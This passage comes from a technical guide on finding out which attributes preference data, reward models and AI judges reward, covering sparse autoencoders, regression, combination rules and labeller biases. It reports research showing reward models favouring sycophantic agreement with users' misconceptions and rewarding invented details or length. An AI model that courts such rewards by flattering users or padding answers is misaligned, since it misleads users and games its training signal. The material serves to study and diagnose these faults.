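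An attribute's final wording may be narrower than what the reward model actually rewards. For example, one final attribute was an unsourced quotation from a named official, but a follow-up test showed that the model rewarded invented details more generally. A developer should therefore read some of the rewritten pairs before settling on a description.

The search leaves out every preference the judge shares, including sound ones such as favouring accurate answers. To include them, a developer could drop the test on J(A) and rank candidates by R(A) alone. Wang and colleagues also note that the same procedure can compare any two evaluators, even when neither is clearly better.

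### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model that proposes attributes from a few examples tends to mention differences that are easy to notice or that it has read about. Movva and colleagues avoid this by first finding the differences statistically across a whole dataset, and only then asking a language model to describe them.

The first step is to use an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting the list for response B from the list for response A gives a third list, d, that represents how the two responses differ. This list contains useful information, but no single number in it corresponds to an attribute like "uses bullets". A difference like that is spread over many of the numbers, and each number contributes to many differences.

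A sparse autoencoder re-expresses such a list in terms of a few features that are easier to interpret. It has two parts. The encoder turns the 1,536 numbers into a short list of feature values, z, and sets most of them to zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original numbers from the few that remain. Leaving out constant terms, the calculation is

$$z = S(W_{e}\,d), \qquad \hat d = W_{d}\,z$$

where W_e and W_d are tables of adjustable numbers, and S keeps the strongest feature values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the tables to make the rebuilt list d̂ as close as possible to d. "Sparse" refers to the zeros. With so few values to work with, the network can rebuild the differences well only if each feature captures something that recurs in many pairs.

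Movva and colleagues use 32 features and limit the average number active per pair to about four, so a pair whose responses differ in many ways can have more. Autoencoders that researchers use to study the inside of a language model may need tens of thousands of features, but two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways. When Movva and colleagues tried larger numbers, the features overlapped more and were harder to interpret, while predictions of the verdicts hardly improved. They train the network to rebuild each difference both from all 32 features and from the first eight alone, which encourages a mixture of broad and specific features.

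Standard sparse autoencoders do not allow negative feature values. When trained on pairs of responses, the network tended to learn each difference twice, once for response A and once for response B, so Movva and colleagues also changed it to allow negative values. For the two kettle responses, a feature for lists might be +2 because A has bullets, and a feature for very short answers might be −1 because B is a single sentence. Most other features would be zero.

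The network is not given the verdicts, so its features describe a dataset's measurable preferences. A later regression on the verdicts shows which of these preferences are also expressed, meaning that they predict the winner.

### Giving the features names

Each feature is a column of numbers, so the developer has to find out what it means. For each feature, Movva and colleagues randomly pick five pairs from the 5% with the highest values. They show these pairs to GPT-5 and ask for a short, concrete description of what distinguishes the two responses. They repeat this with different examples until they have five possible descriptions.

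Movva and colleagues choose among the names by testing each on 300 pairs in which the feature is active and which the naming model hasn't seen. GPT-5 mini reads the name, but not the feature's values, and marks each pair +1 if the name fits response A better, −1 if it fits response B better, and 0 if it fits neither. A good name's marks should correlate with the feature's values, so they keep the name with the highest correlation if it is statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested. Otherwise, they leave the feature out of the analysis.

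This test removes names that have nothing to do with the feature, but it doesn't guarantee a precise match. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 would pass, where 1 is perfect agreement. Movva and colleagues describe the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. In their Reddit results, for example, a feature named as a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote raised the predicted win rate by 29 percentage points, while one named as a detailed response of several sentences with explanations lowered it by 10. The two features must measure different things, but a reader couldn't tell from the names what those things are.

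In Community Alignment, 31 of the 32 features had names that passed the test, and 29 of those predicted the verdicts. In LMArena, 22 had names that passed and 7 predicted the verdicts. This doesn't necessarily mean that Community Alignment's annotators had more preferences, because it was the largest dataset and small effects are easier to detect with more data. The table below gives some of the attributes with large effects. As before, each figure compares responses of equal length.

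| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 points |
| Community Alignment | Answers directly with practical suggestions | +36 points |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 points |
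| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 points |

Anyone writing a list in advance would have included some of these attributes. Others are specific to one dataset, such as recommending places off the beaten path, which carries a penalty of 7 points in Community Alignment.

### What the features miss

Movva and colleagues compared the predictions of 32 features with those of a reward model trained on the same verdicts, to see how much the features leave out. They used AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena and 30% for HH-RLHF.

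Most of the loss on HH-RLHF occurred before the autoencoder was applied. The reward model reached 0.789, a simple statistical model that used the full embeddings reached 0.647, and the features reached 0.587. An autoencoder can't recover a difference that is missing from the embeddings. Embeddings mainly reflect what a text is about and how it is written, so they may barely change when a response gets one fact wrong. This is a good reason to add attributes such as factual accuracy by hand.

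The method also finds an attribute only if it is common enough in the data to help the network rebuild the differences. For example, three spaces between words would not become a feature if no response had them. Wang and colleagues had less success finding undesirable features that raise rewards with sparse autoencoders than with their search, though they still consider the approach promising. Other researchers train autoencoders on a reward model's internal numbers, which can reveal what that model represents.

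### Comparing features with proposed principles

Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets. They took each method's top 10 attributes for each dataset, 50 per method, and tested how many helped to predict the verdicts after controlling for length and the method's other attributes. Of their own attributes, 43 were statistically significant, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When they put both methods' attributes into one analysis, the counts fell to 34 and 21.

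One of the methods they compared was their own, although they used the code and settings that Findeis and colleagues had published for Inverse Constitutional AI. The test also favours feature learning, because attributes do better in it when they don't overlap. A sparse autoencoder learns to produce something close to that, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI ranks each principle by how well it performs on its own. Feature learning also lost its advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Each method had eight significant attributes there when tested separately, but in the joint analysis Inverse Constitutional AI kept all eight and feature learning kept four.

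The two methods also found different kinds of attributes. Inverse Constitutional AI tended to find general ones, such as answering the question with specifics. It missed the penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment and the preference for headings, lists and bold type in LMArena. It may have missed the formatting preference because it kept only ten principles. When Findeis and colleagues tested 400 candidate principles on data from LMArena, the principle of choosing the response with a numbered list matched the recorded preference in 62% of the pairs to which it applied. Since both methods contributed significant attributes to the joint analysis, a developer who has the resources has reason to run both.

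### Which method to use

The choice depends mostly on what data the developer has. With a few dozen pairs, Inverse Constitutional AI is the practical option. Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 AlpacaEval pairs at a time and tested them on another 65, at a total cost of about $2.20 per run. They also derived principles for individual LMArena users from 9 and 12 verdicts, which left none for testing, so those principles describe the verdicts they came from and may not predict new ones.

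A sparse autoencoder is more suitable when the developer has a large set of existing pairs and no clear idea of what is in it, because it covers the whole dataset and can find specific attributes that a proposer might miss. It is also the natural choice for checking new responses before annotation. For finding faults in a working reward model, the evolutionary search has the advantage that it can create text that isn't in any dataset and test how the model scores it. That search needs a rewriter and many calls to a judge, so it makes sense to limit it to the most important topics.

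A fixed list is best for repeated measurements, such as comparing several evaluators or checking each new version of one. The list can be drawn from discovered attributes. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, so the features from different datasets didn't correspond. To compare datasets, they therefore used a fixed list of 12 discovered attributes that were general enough to apply widely. A developer can likewise discover attributes once, add any suspected attributes that the search missed, and then keep the list fixed.

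Before labelling, the developer should merge duplicate attributes and tidy their wording. In their naming prompt, Movva and colleagues rule out descriptions such as "is helpful", which are too vague to apply consistently, and ask for something that a single response could have or lack. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to propose explanations, calls for attributes that a small edit could add or remove. "Is clear and well organised" meets neither requirement, because it combines two qualities and a rewriter could change either in many ways. "Puts each step on its own line" is narrower, but a labeller can recognise it and a rewriter can remove it without changing the advice.

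## Labelling responses and estimating what each attribute is worth

Once the attributes are chosen, the labeller labels the responses, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute counts. These estimates depend on the form of the labels, which other factors the model controls for, and the combination rule, which turns several labels into one predicted verdict.

### One response at a time, or two side by side

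*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) labelled summaries one at a time to find out why people preferred some to others. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions about each summary, such as whether it expressed its ideas clearly. The researchers chose yes/no questions because different people interpret five- and seven-point scales differently. GPT-4 also split each summary into single facts and checked them against the original text, so that the researchers could count the invented ones. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) also labelled responses one at a time, but had a language model score each response on 13 attributes, such as readability and factual accuracy. Unlike yes/no labels, scores can show that one detailed answer is more detailed than another.

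Labelling each response on its own saves work when there are several responses to each prompt. Eight responses need eight labels per attribute, while comparing every pair would need 28. Each response also gets its own marks, so a developer can later score a new response without comparing it with another. But when two responses get the same mark, any small difference between them is lost.

A labeller that sees both responses can pick up smaller differences. It answers "A", "B" or "neither", and the developer records these as +1, −1 and 0. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, reminded GPT-4 with every question that the two responses might be equal. Clifford and colleagues instead told their labellers to choose the better fit when uncertain, and to answer "None" only if a principle could not apply to either text. This wording produces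 fewer zeros, but some of the extra labels will be guesses.

### Coverage and accuracy

Two figures describe how an attribute relates to the verdicts. Its coverage is the share of pairs in which the label favours one response over the other. Its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the favoured response won. An accuracy well below 50% means that responses with the attribute tend to lose.

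Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, measured the coverage and accuracy of rules that a program can apply. In a sample of HH-RLHF, a rule to choose the longer response covered 88.5% of pairs and was right in 52.4% of them. A rule to choose the response with fewer offensive words was right 60% of the time but covered only 1.3% of pairs. On a much smaller dataset, in which mostly graduate students compared answers from six chatbots, the length rule covered 95.3% of pairs and was right in 70.0% of them.

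If we follow an attribute wherever it applies and guess everywhere else, the expected gain over guessing is

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy} - 50\%)$$

This is 2.1 percentage points for length in HH-RLHF and 19 points in the chatbot comparisons. It is about 0.1 points for offensive words, although the few pairs that rule covers may matter for safety.

Neither figure separates an attribute's effect from the effects of others that appear with it. Hu and colleagues' ranking method has the same weakness. They counted every attribute found only in the winning summary as beating every attribute found only in the losing one. An attribute with no effect can therefore rise in the ranking because it often appears alongside one that helps summaries win.

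### Separating lists from length

Suppose a developer has 200 pairs in which one response has a list and the other doesn't. The response with the list wins 124 times, or 62%, which looks like a preference for lists. But lists tend to come with longer responses, so the developer splits the pairs by length:

| The response with the list is | Pairs | Its wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
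| The longer one | 160 | 112 | 70% | +0.85 |
| The shorter one | 40 | 12 | 30% | −0.85 |
| Either | 200 | 124 | 62% | +0.49 |

The log-odds in the last column are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the win rate. They are zero at 50% and equally far from zero at 70% and 30%. If a list adds an amount β_list to the log-odds and being longer adds β_length, the first two rows give two equations:

$$\beta_{\text{list}} + \beta_{\text{length}} = 0.85, \qquad \beta_{\text{list}} - \beta_{\text{length}} = -0.85$$

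Adding the two equations gives β_list = 0, so β_length = 0.85. The longer response wins 70% of the time whether or not it has the list. Responses with lists won 62% of comparisons overall only because the list was in the longer response in 160 of the 200 pairs. If the shorter responses with lists had instead won 20 of their 40 comparisons, the right side of the second equation would have been 0, and lists and length would each have had a weight of about 0.42.

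The estimated weight of zero is imprecise because the second row has only 40 pairs. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.38 either way, so a list could still move an evenly matched response's chance of winning from 50% to anywhere between 41% and 59%. To narrow that range, the developer needs more pairs like those in the second row.

With many attributes, a program solves the same kind of problem by logistic regression:

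$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j d_j + \gamma\,\ell\Big)$$

Here d_j is the label for attribute j, which is +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does and 0 otherwise. If the labeller gave each response a number, d_j is the difference between the two numbers. The length control ℓ is the difference in word count, and γ is its weight. The constant α captures any tendency to choose whichever response comes first. For a reward model, the developer can predict the difference between the two scores instead of the winner. The weights are then in score points, and the estimate also uses how close each comparison was.

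Controlling for length changes what the weights mean. If an evaluator rewards detail, and detailed responses are longer, some of the reward for detail will be counted as a reward for length. The weight on detail then applies only to responses of equal length. That is the right comparison for a developer who suspects padding, but it may understate how much the evaluator rewards thorough answers. It is worth fitting the regression with and without the control and reporting both results.

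### What a coefficient and a change in win rate mean

Raising an attribute's label by one unit multiplies the odds of winning by e^β, where β is the attribute's coefficient. For a coefficient of 0.85, the multiplier is about 2.3, which turns even odds into odds of 7 to 3. Movva and colleagues rescale every feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in that dataset. Without rescaling, the coefficient for one extra word would be tiny even if length decided most verdicts, so comparing it with the coefficient for a yes/no attribute would be meaningless.

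A change in win rate is easier to picture, but researchers calculate it in different ways. Movva and colleagues report the difference between a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the attribute than the other response and when it has less, holding length constant. Sharma and colleagues report how far the attribute moves the predicted win rate from 50%. In an otherwise even pair, a coefficient of 0.85 gives a win rate of 70% with more of the attribute and 30% with less, which is a 40-point effect by the first method and a 20-point effect by the second.

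The same coefficient changes the chance of winning less when one response is already strongly favoured. If a response has a 95% chance of winning, adding 0.85 to its log-odds raises that chance by less than 3 points. A small average change in win rate can therefore mean either that the attribute has little weight or that other differences between the responses already decided most of the comparisons.

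All these figures remain correlations, since the regression can hold equal only what the developer has measured.

### The sycophancy study

The usual form of this approach comes from Sharma and colleagues, who wanted to know whether human feedback encourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They used Claude 2 to suggest attributes and merged similar ones into 24 questions, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or more in line with the user's stated beliefs. They then used GPT-4 to answer these questions for 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In their results, they combined the two questions about agreeing with the user's stated and implied views, leaving 23 attributes.

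They related these labels to the annotators' choices with a Bayesian logistic regression. "Bayesian" here means that they first assumed each weight was probably close to zero, and fitting the regression moved it away from zero only as far as the data required. This makes an attribute less likely to get a large weight by chance.

The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 held-out pairs. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, had reached about 72%, a difference within the margin of error. No single attribute had a very large effect. The largest moved the chance of winning by about 6 points from 50%, or about 12 points on the scale that Movva and colleagues use. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of a win, although a confident, authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis.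 Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, but it conflicts with agreement whenever the user is wrong.

Several checks support this result. Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and also refitted it with individual attributes removed. The sizes of the effects changed, but the general pattern did not. Labels from Claude 2 gave similar results to those from GPT-4. The main weakness is that the regression did not include word count. Questions about whether a response was concise or exhaustive only partly account for length, so some of the apparent reward for an authoritative tone, for example, may be a reward for longer answers.

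The features that Movva and colleagues learned captured, on average across datasets, about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, while 23 labels from GPT-4 predicted verdicts nearly as well as a reward model. The two studies used different measures and different data, but the kind of attribute probably explains part of the gap. To say which response is more relevant, better written or more logically sound, GPT-4 has to consider much of what it would consider in judging which is better overall. Such labels predict verdicts well, but we learn less from them about what the annotators noticed than we would from a narrow attribute.

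Sharma and colleagues tested for the same tendency in Claude 2's reward model, which was trained partly on this data. They wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. The comparison with full explanations is the better evidence because the bare corrections were at a disadvantage. They gave no details, and the researchers had picked the sycophantic responses from thousands of samples for their high scores on another reward model.

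### What later work added

Movva and colleagues added the control for length and replaced brainstormed attributes with ones learned from the data. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that an automatic procedure could also replace the attributes that Go and colleagues had written by hand. The procedure's attributes predicted preferences about as well as the same number of handwritten ones, and better when more were used.

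The weights can also differ between people. A single weight for each attribute describes an average annotator and may not match any real one. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each annotator, assuming that these weights vary around a common average. Annotators disagreed most about whether prose or lists were better. On average they strongly favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred prose. A reward model trained on the pooled verdicts would tend to learn the majority's preference and apply it to everyone.

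A linear model assumes that a judge's overall grade is a weighted sum of its marks on each criterion. *Learning What Evaluators Value* examines what happens when that assumption is wrong. Suppose a judge's overall grade for an answer is the lower of its marks for accuracy and clarity. If nearly every answer in the data is accurate but unclear, the clarity mark sets nearly every grade, and a regression will show that only clarity matters. In a dataset of clear but inaccurate answers, the same judge would seem to grade only on accuracy. The paper proves that a linear model fitted to unbalanced data can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance.

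To fix this, it assumes only that a higher mark on one criterion never lowers the overall grade, and lets the data determine the rest. On hotel reviews, this cut the reducible error, the part a better model could remove, by up to 69% compared with linear regression, though the improvement was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. The assumption is reasonable for accuracy but not for length, since an answer can be too long. For attributes like length, a developer can check whether the win rate keeps rising as the difference between the two responses grows.

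### A list of attributes is not yet a rule

A regression combines labels by multiplying each one by its weight and adding up the results. A list of principles from a method such as Inverse Constitutional AI has no rule for combining them. Suppose that one principle favours accurate answers, another favours concise answers and a third favours answers that contain lists. If response A is more accurate but response B is shorter and contains a list, B wins by majority vote, whereas A wins if accuracy has priority, and the principles don't specify which rule to use.

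Clifford and colleagues therefore divide the work among three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator labels each pair according to each principle, and an executor turns the labels or the principles into a verdict. The annotator is our labeller, and the executor applies the combination rule. Different language models can interpret the same principle differently, so an explanation also depends on which model is the annotator.

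To measure how much the executor matters, they kept the principles fixed and changed only the executor. They used three datasets, six language models and lists of up to 30 principles. One executor was an AI judge that read the principles as text. The others used only the labels. A majority vote counts all the labels equally, while a priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. A decision tree is a flow chart learned from the data, and boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees. The table gives results on held-out pairs, first with the original principles and then with the refined ones from ICAI+.

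| Combination rule | Verdicts predicted correctly | Agreement with the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% → 65.5% | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% → 64.6% | 73.4% → 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% → 62.5% | 71.0% → 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% → 64.6% | 72.8% → 76.5% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% → 62.3% | 67.3% → 74.8% |

With the original principles, the AI judge and the majority vote gave different verdicts on more than a quarter of the pairs. Refining the principles reduced this to just over a fifth and made the majority vote about as accurate as the judge. The agreement figures have margins of error of around 4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The results suggest that some of the judge's original advantage came from vague or narrow principles, which the judge could interpret but a simple count could not. A developer who reports a list of principles and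 its accuracy should therefore also name the method that applied them.

### Why a small tree can't count votes

A decision tree is a poor way to represent a decision that depends on many weak considerations at once, even though anyone can follow a path through it to a verdict. Clifford and colleagues prove this for the majority vote.

A decision tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among 31 principles, each voting for A or B, would be too large to read. Each branching point in the tree reads one vote, and each path ends at a leaf, which gives the verdict. A path can end in "A" only after it has read at least 16 votes for A, since otherwise the unread votes could still give B the majority. That leaves at most 15 votes unread, so the path covers at most 2¹⁵ combinations of votes. A has the majority in 2³⁰ combinations, so the tree needs at least 2³⁰ ÷ 2¹⁵ = 2¹⁵, or 32,768, leaves for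 A alone. A tree of a readable size has perhaps eight leaves in all. A priority vote over the same principles needs only 63 leaves, even if some principles don't apply to a pair.

For this reason, small trees tend to produce explanations in which a few attributes take priority and the rest have no effect, regardless of how the evaluator actually works. An attribute may be missing from a small tree only because the tree had no room for it. Boosted trees avoid this problem by adding up many small contributions, but nobody can read hundreds of trees as an explanation. When many attributes each contribute a little, a weighted sum works better, with one number for each attribute.

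### What an AI judge adds to the principles

An AI judge given a list of principles can ignore a vague one, resolve a conflict between two others, or fall back on preferences from its own training when none of the principles fits. Clifford and colleagues point out that some of the accuracy then comes from the judge and not from the principles.

Their results fit this account. The majority vote was right on 69.5% of the pairs used to select the principles and 60.7% of new pairs, while the AI judge fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. Part of the majority vote's drop is overfitting, because they chose the principles to suit a majority vote on the first set of pairs. But a judge that relied only partly on the list would also show a smaller drop. In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o matched more human verdicts without a constitution than with one, which is more direct evidence that a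 judge can do well without the principles.

Running the same judge on the same pairs without the principles shows how much the principles contribute. This comparison is essential when the evaluator under study is itself an AI judge, because two copies of one language model will often agree no matter which principles one of them is given. A developer could easily mistake that agreement for proof that the principles are right.

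### Evaluators built with an explicit rule

Instead of explaining an evaluator afterwards, a developer can build one that scores attributes first and combines them by a visible rule. Go and colleagues did this with their 13 attributes. A response's score is the weighted sum of its marks, with weights from a logistic regression on human choices. They illustrate it with two answers to a question about what one can create with Java. One is a sentence describing Java as a language for making applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". For the three attributes with the largest weights, the calculation is as follows:

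| Attribute | Weight | Difference in marks | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 2.26 | 0.42 |

Together these contribute 0.83, which would give the full sentence a 70% chance of winning if nothing else differed. Factual accuracy has the smallest weight of the three but contributes the most, because the two answers differ most in their marks for it. The weights describe the evaluator's general tendencies, so explaining a single verdict also requires the differences in marks between the two answers.

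An explicit rule doesn't have to reduce quality. Go and colleagues had each evaluator choose the best of 16 responses, and Claude 2 then compared the choice with a random response from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, an ordinary reward model's choices won 58.8% of the time. An explicit evaluator built on the same language model, Flan-T5, won 74.2%, and one that took its marks from GPT-3.5 won 81.0%. On the Reddit data, the ordinary reward model and the Flan-T5 explicit evaluator were too close to separate. The explicit evaluators were also more stable. When the researchers trained two copies on different data, both still gave similar scores to the responses that one of them had picked, while the scores of two ordinary reward models diverged. An explicit evaluator has only 14 weights to learn, so it has less room to fit accidents in the data. These experiments used small models from 2023, so they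 don't show that an explicit evaluator would beat a current reward model.

Li, in a post for the open-source project RLHFlow, combined attribute scores with a decision tree instead. Li used data from HelpSteer2, in which people had rated responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. To compare evaluators, Li first fitted a separate tree to each one's verdicts on the same pairs. The trees for human annotators and for GPT-4o both started with the difference in helpfulness, followed by correctness and coherence. The tree for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, started with verbosity.

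Li then retrained the last layer of a Skywork reward model to predict the five ratings and added a tree with three levels of branching. The result scored 95.4 on the original RewardBench, compared with 94.3 for the Skywork model alone. The new version had also learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings, so the gain may have come from them rather than the tree. The tree takes the differences between two responses as input, so unlike a weighted sum, it doesn't give each response its own score.

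These evaluators make the last step visible, but their explanations are only as informative as their attributes. "Helpfulness" in HelpSteer2 rates how helpful the response is overall, so a tree that starts with it mostly restates the verdict. Refitting the tree without it would show more. The marks can also be misleading. In the Java example, GPT-3.5 gave "Robots" a low mark for factual accuracy, but the answer is poor rather than false, since people do program robots in Java. The weight on "factual accuracy" therefore partly reflects whatever else led GPT-3.5 to give low marks.

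## Errors introduced by the model that does the labelling

Random labelling mistakes, which fall equally on winning and losing responses, make a real effect look smaller in the regression. Systematic mistakes favour one side and can make an attribute that has no effect look important.

### How mistakes change a win rate

Suppose that the more specific response in a pair wins 70% of the time. The labeller names the wrong response in 20% of pairs, regardless of which one won. When it is right, the response it names wins 70% of the time. When it is wrong, it has named the less specific response, which wins 30% of the time. The developer observes

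$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.62$$

An error rate of e multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. Here the multiplier is 0.6, which shrinks a 20-point effect to 12 points. A developer who knows the error rate can divide by 0.6 to recover the true figure. Without this correction, attributes that are hard to label will seem to matter less than those that are easy to label. Random mistakes can also cause a regression to assign part of one attribute's effect to another. If the labeller often misjudges detail, while a program counts words exactly, the regression will assign some of the effect of detail to length.

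Now suppose that an attribute has no effect, so the response with more of it wins half the time. In 80% of pairs the labeller can easily tell which response that is. The other 20% are unclear, and there it always names the response that the evaluator preferred:

$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 0.60$$

The labeller's errors have created a false effect. If a careful reader would have split the unclear pairs evenly, this labeller is wrong in only 10% of all pairs. It is more accurate than the first labeller but also more misleading. Collecting more pairs makes the problem worse because it shrinks the margin of error. With 4,000 pairs, the margin is about 1.5 points, and the false effect looks certain.

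This can happen even when the labeller isn't shown the verdict. If it credits unclear pairs to whichever response it rates higher overall, and the evaluator picks the same response 70% of the time, the observed win rate is 54%.

Repeating a question and averaging the answers reduces random errors, but it does not correct a model's consistent harshness or leniency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a mean flip rate of 13.6% when judges repeated a judgment at a temperature of 1, and averaging several trials reduced the noise. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each graded 977 Brazilian exam essays three times. Nine were consistent enough to need only one reading, yet their average scores differed greatly. On a scale of 1,000, the harshest of the 12 scored the essays 189 points below the human scores, and the most lenient scored them 30 points above.

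### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Social scientists have the same problem when they use language models to label texts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than another's, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. This happened in about 31% of cases with the best models and 50% with the smallest, on a measure that gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect.

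| Source of labels | Found an effect where there was none | Missed a real effect | Reversed a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels hid nearly every real effect but rarely created a false one. GPT-4o's labels hid far fewer real effects but created false ones three times as often, which suggests that many of its mistakes were systematic. On one task, some labels scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Newer models probably label better, but Baumann and colleagues found diminishing returns from size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters led to wrong conclusions only 5 percentage points less often than one with 8 billion.

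They also show how easily someone could get a desired result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. A developer who tries several labellers and keeps the one with the clearest results could get a false positive in the same way without intending to. It is safer to fix the model and prompt before looking at any weights, and to report every combination tried.

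### Order and overall impression

A labeller that compares two responses may favour one position. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and set-up. The direction of the bias also needs checking for each model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's answer on 908 pairs of summaries, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was affected on only 142 pairs and favoured the second summary much less strongly.

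If the responses are shown in random order, a position bias acts like random error and shrinks the estimates. The error becomes systematic when the order is related to the verdict. Many preference datasets list the "chosen" response first. If a developer forgets to shuffle the responses and the labeller picks the first one whenever it is unsure, the result will be the false 60% in the example above. Labelling responses one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the score options and the order of the criteria in the prompt also bias the scores.

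A general impression of quality can influence labels for specific attributes, which psychologists call a halo effect. On the benchmark Arena-Hard Auto, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria that popular judges scored. Part of such a correlation is real, because a good answer tends to be good in several ways. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's harshness, then measured the correlation that remained between scores for five writing skills. It averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across the judges. On English essays that trained people had also scored, one of the two human raters showed a halo at least as strong as any judge's.

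Cao and colleagues report figures that suggest which attributes are most at risk. They compared the labels of 19 judges, counting only labels that stayed the same when the order changed:

| Attribute | Agreement on all pairs | Agreement when two judges picked different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Humour | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Formatting | 86.4% | 85.7% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.4% | 66.4% |
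| Quality of strategy | 90.1% | 68.7% |
| Internal consistency | 78.5% | 60.3% |

When two judges disagree about which response is better, they still agree about which is wordier, but they agree much less about which is more correct. Each judge may be labelling a response more correct because it prefers that response, or the judges may prefer different responses because they disagree about correctness. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a label such as "more correct" overlaps heavily with the labeller's overall verdict, as the broad labels in the sycophancy study probably did.

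Showing the labeller the evaluator's verdict or score can cause the same error more directly, because the labeller can use it to settle every unclear pair. People may also be susceptible. In a small study by Cao and colleagues, human raters chose a winner before comparing attributes, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have anchored the raters' answers. A developer who suspects that verdicts are influencing the labels can label a sample twice, once with the real verdicts and once with them reversed. If a label changes more often than it does when the labelling is repeated with the same verdicts, it depends on the verdict.

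### Text from the labeller's own family

Language models often rate their own writing, or that of closely related models, more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions without knowing who wrote them. Judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. One of those two answers was the judge's own, so the result doesn't show whether judges favour their whole family or only themselves. A rubric did not explain the result, because seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers without one, when asked only about overall quality.

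*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias. Two models, 5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, graded their own and each other's answers against a detailed rubric. The average scores each model gave the two sets of answers differed by at most 0.012, and all were near 0.87. A study of two models can't rule out the bias elsewhere, and the medical study also supplied a rubric in its main test. The task and the detail of the rubric may both matter.

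A judge may also be right to score its own answers highly, if they are better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts only cases in which a judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. It then divides the judge's tendency to make this error on its own outputs by its tendency to make it on unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The same calculation works for attribute labels if people have labelled some of the responses.

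Self-preference distorts an explanation most when models from the labeller's own family wrote many of the winning responses. The labeller may mark those responses as clearer or more accurate than they are, which will make clarity and accuracy seem to explain the wins. Using pairs in which the same model wrote both responses avoids this, as does using a labeller from a family that wrote none of the responses.

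### The same words, read differently

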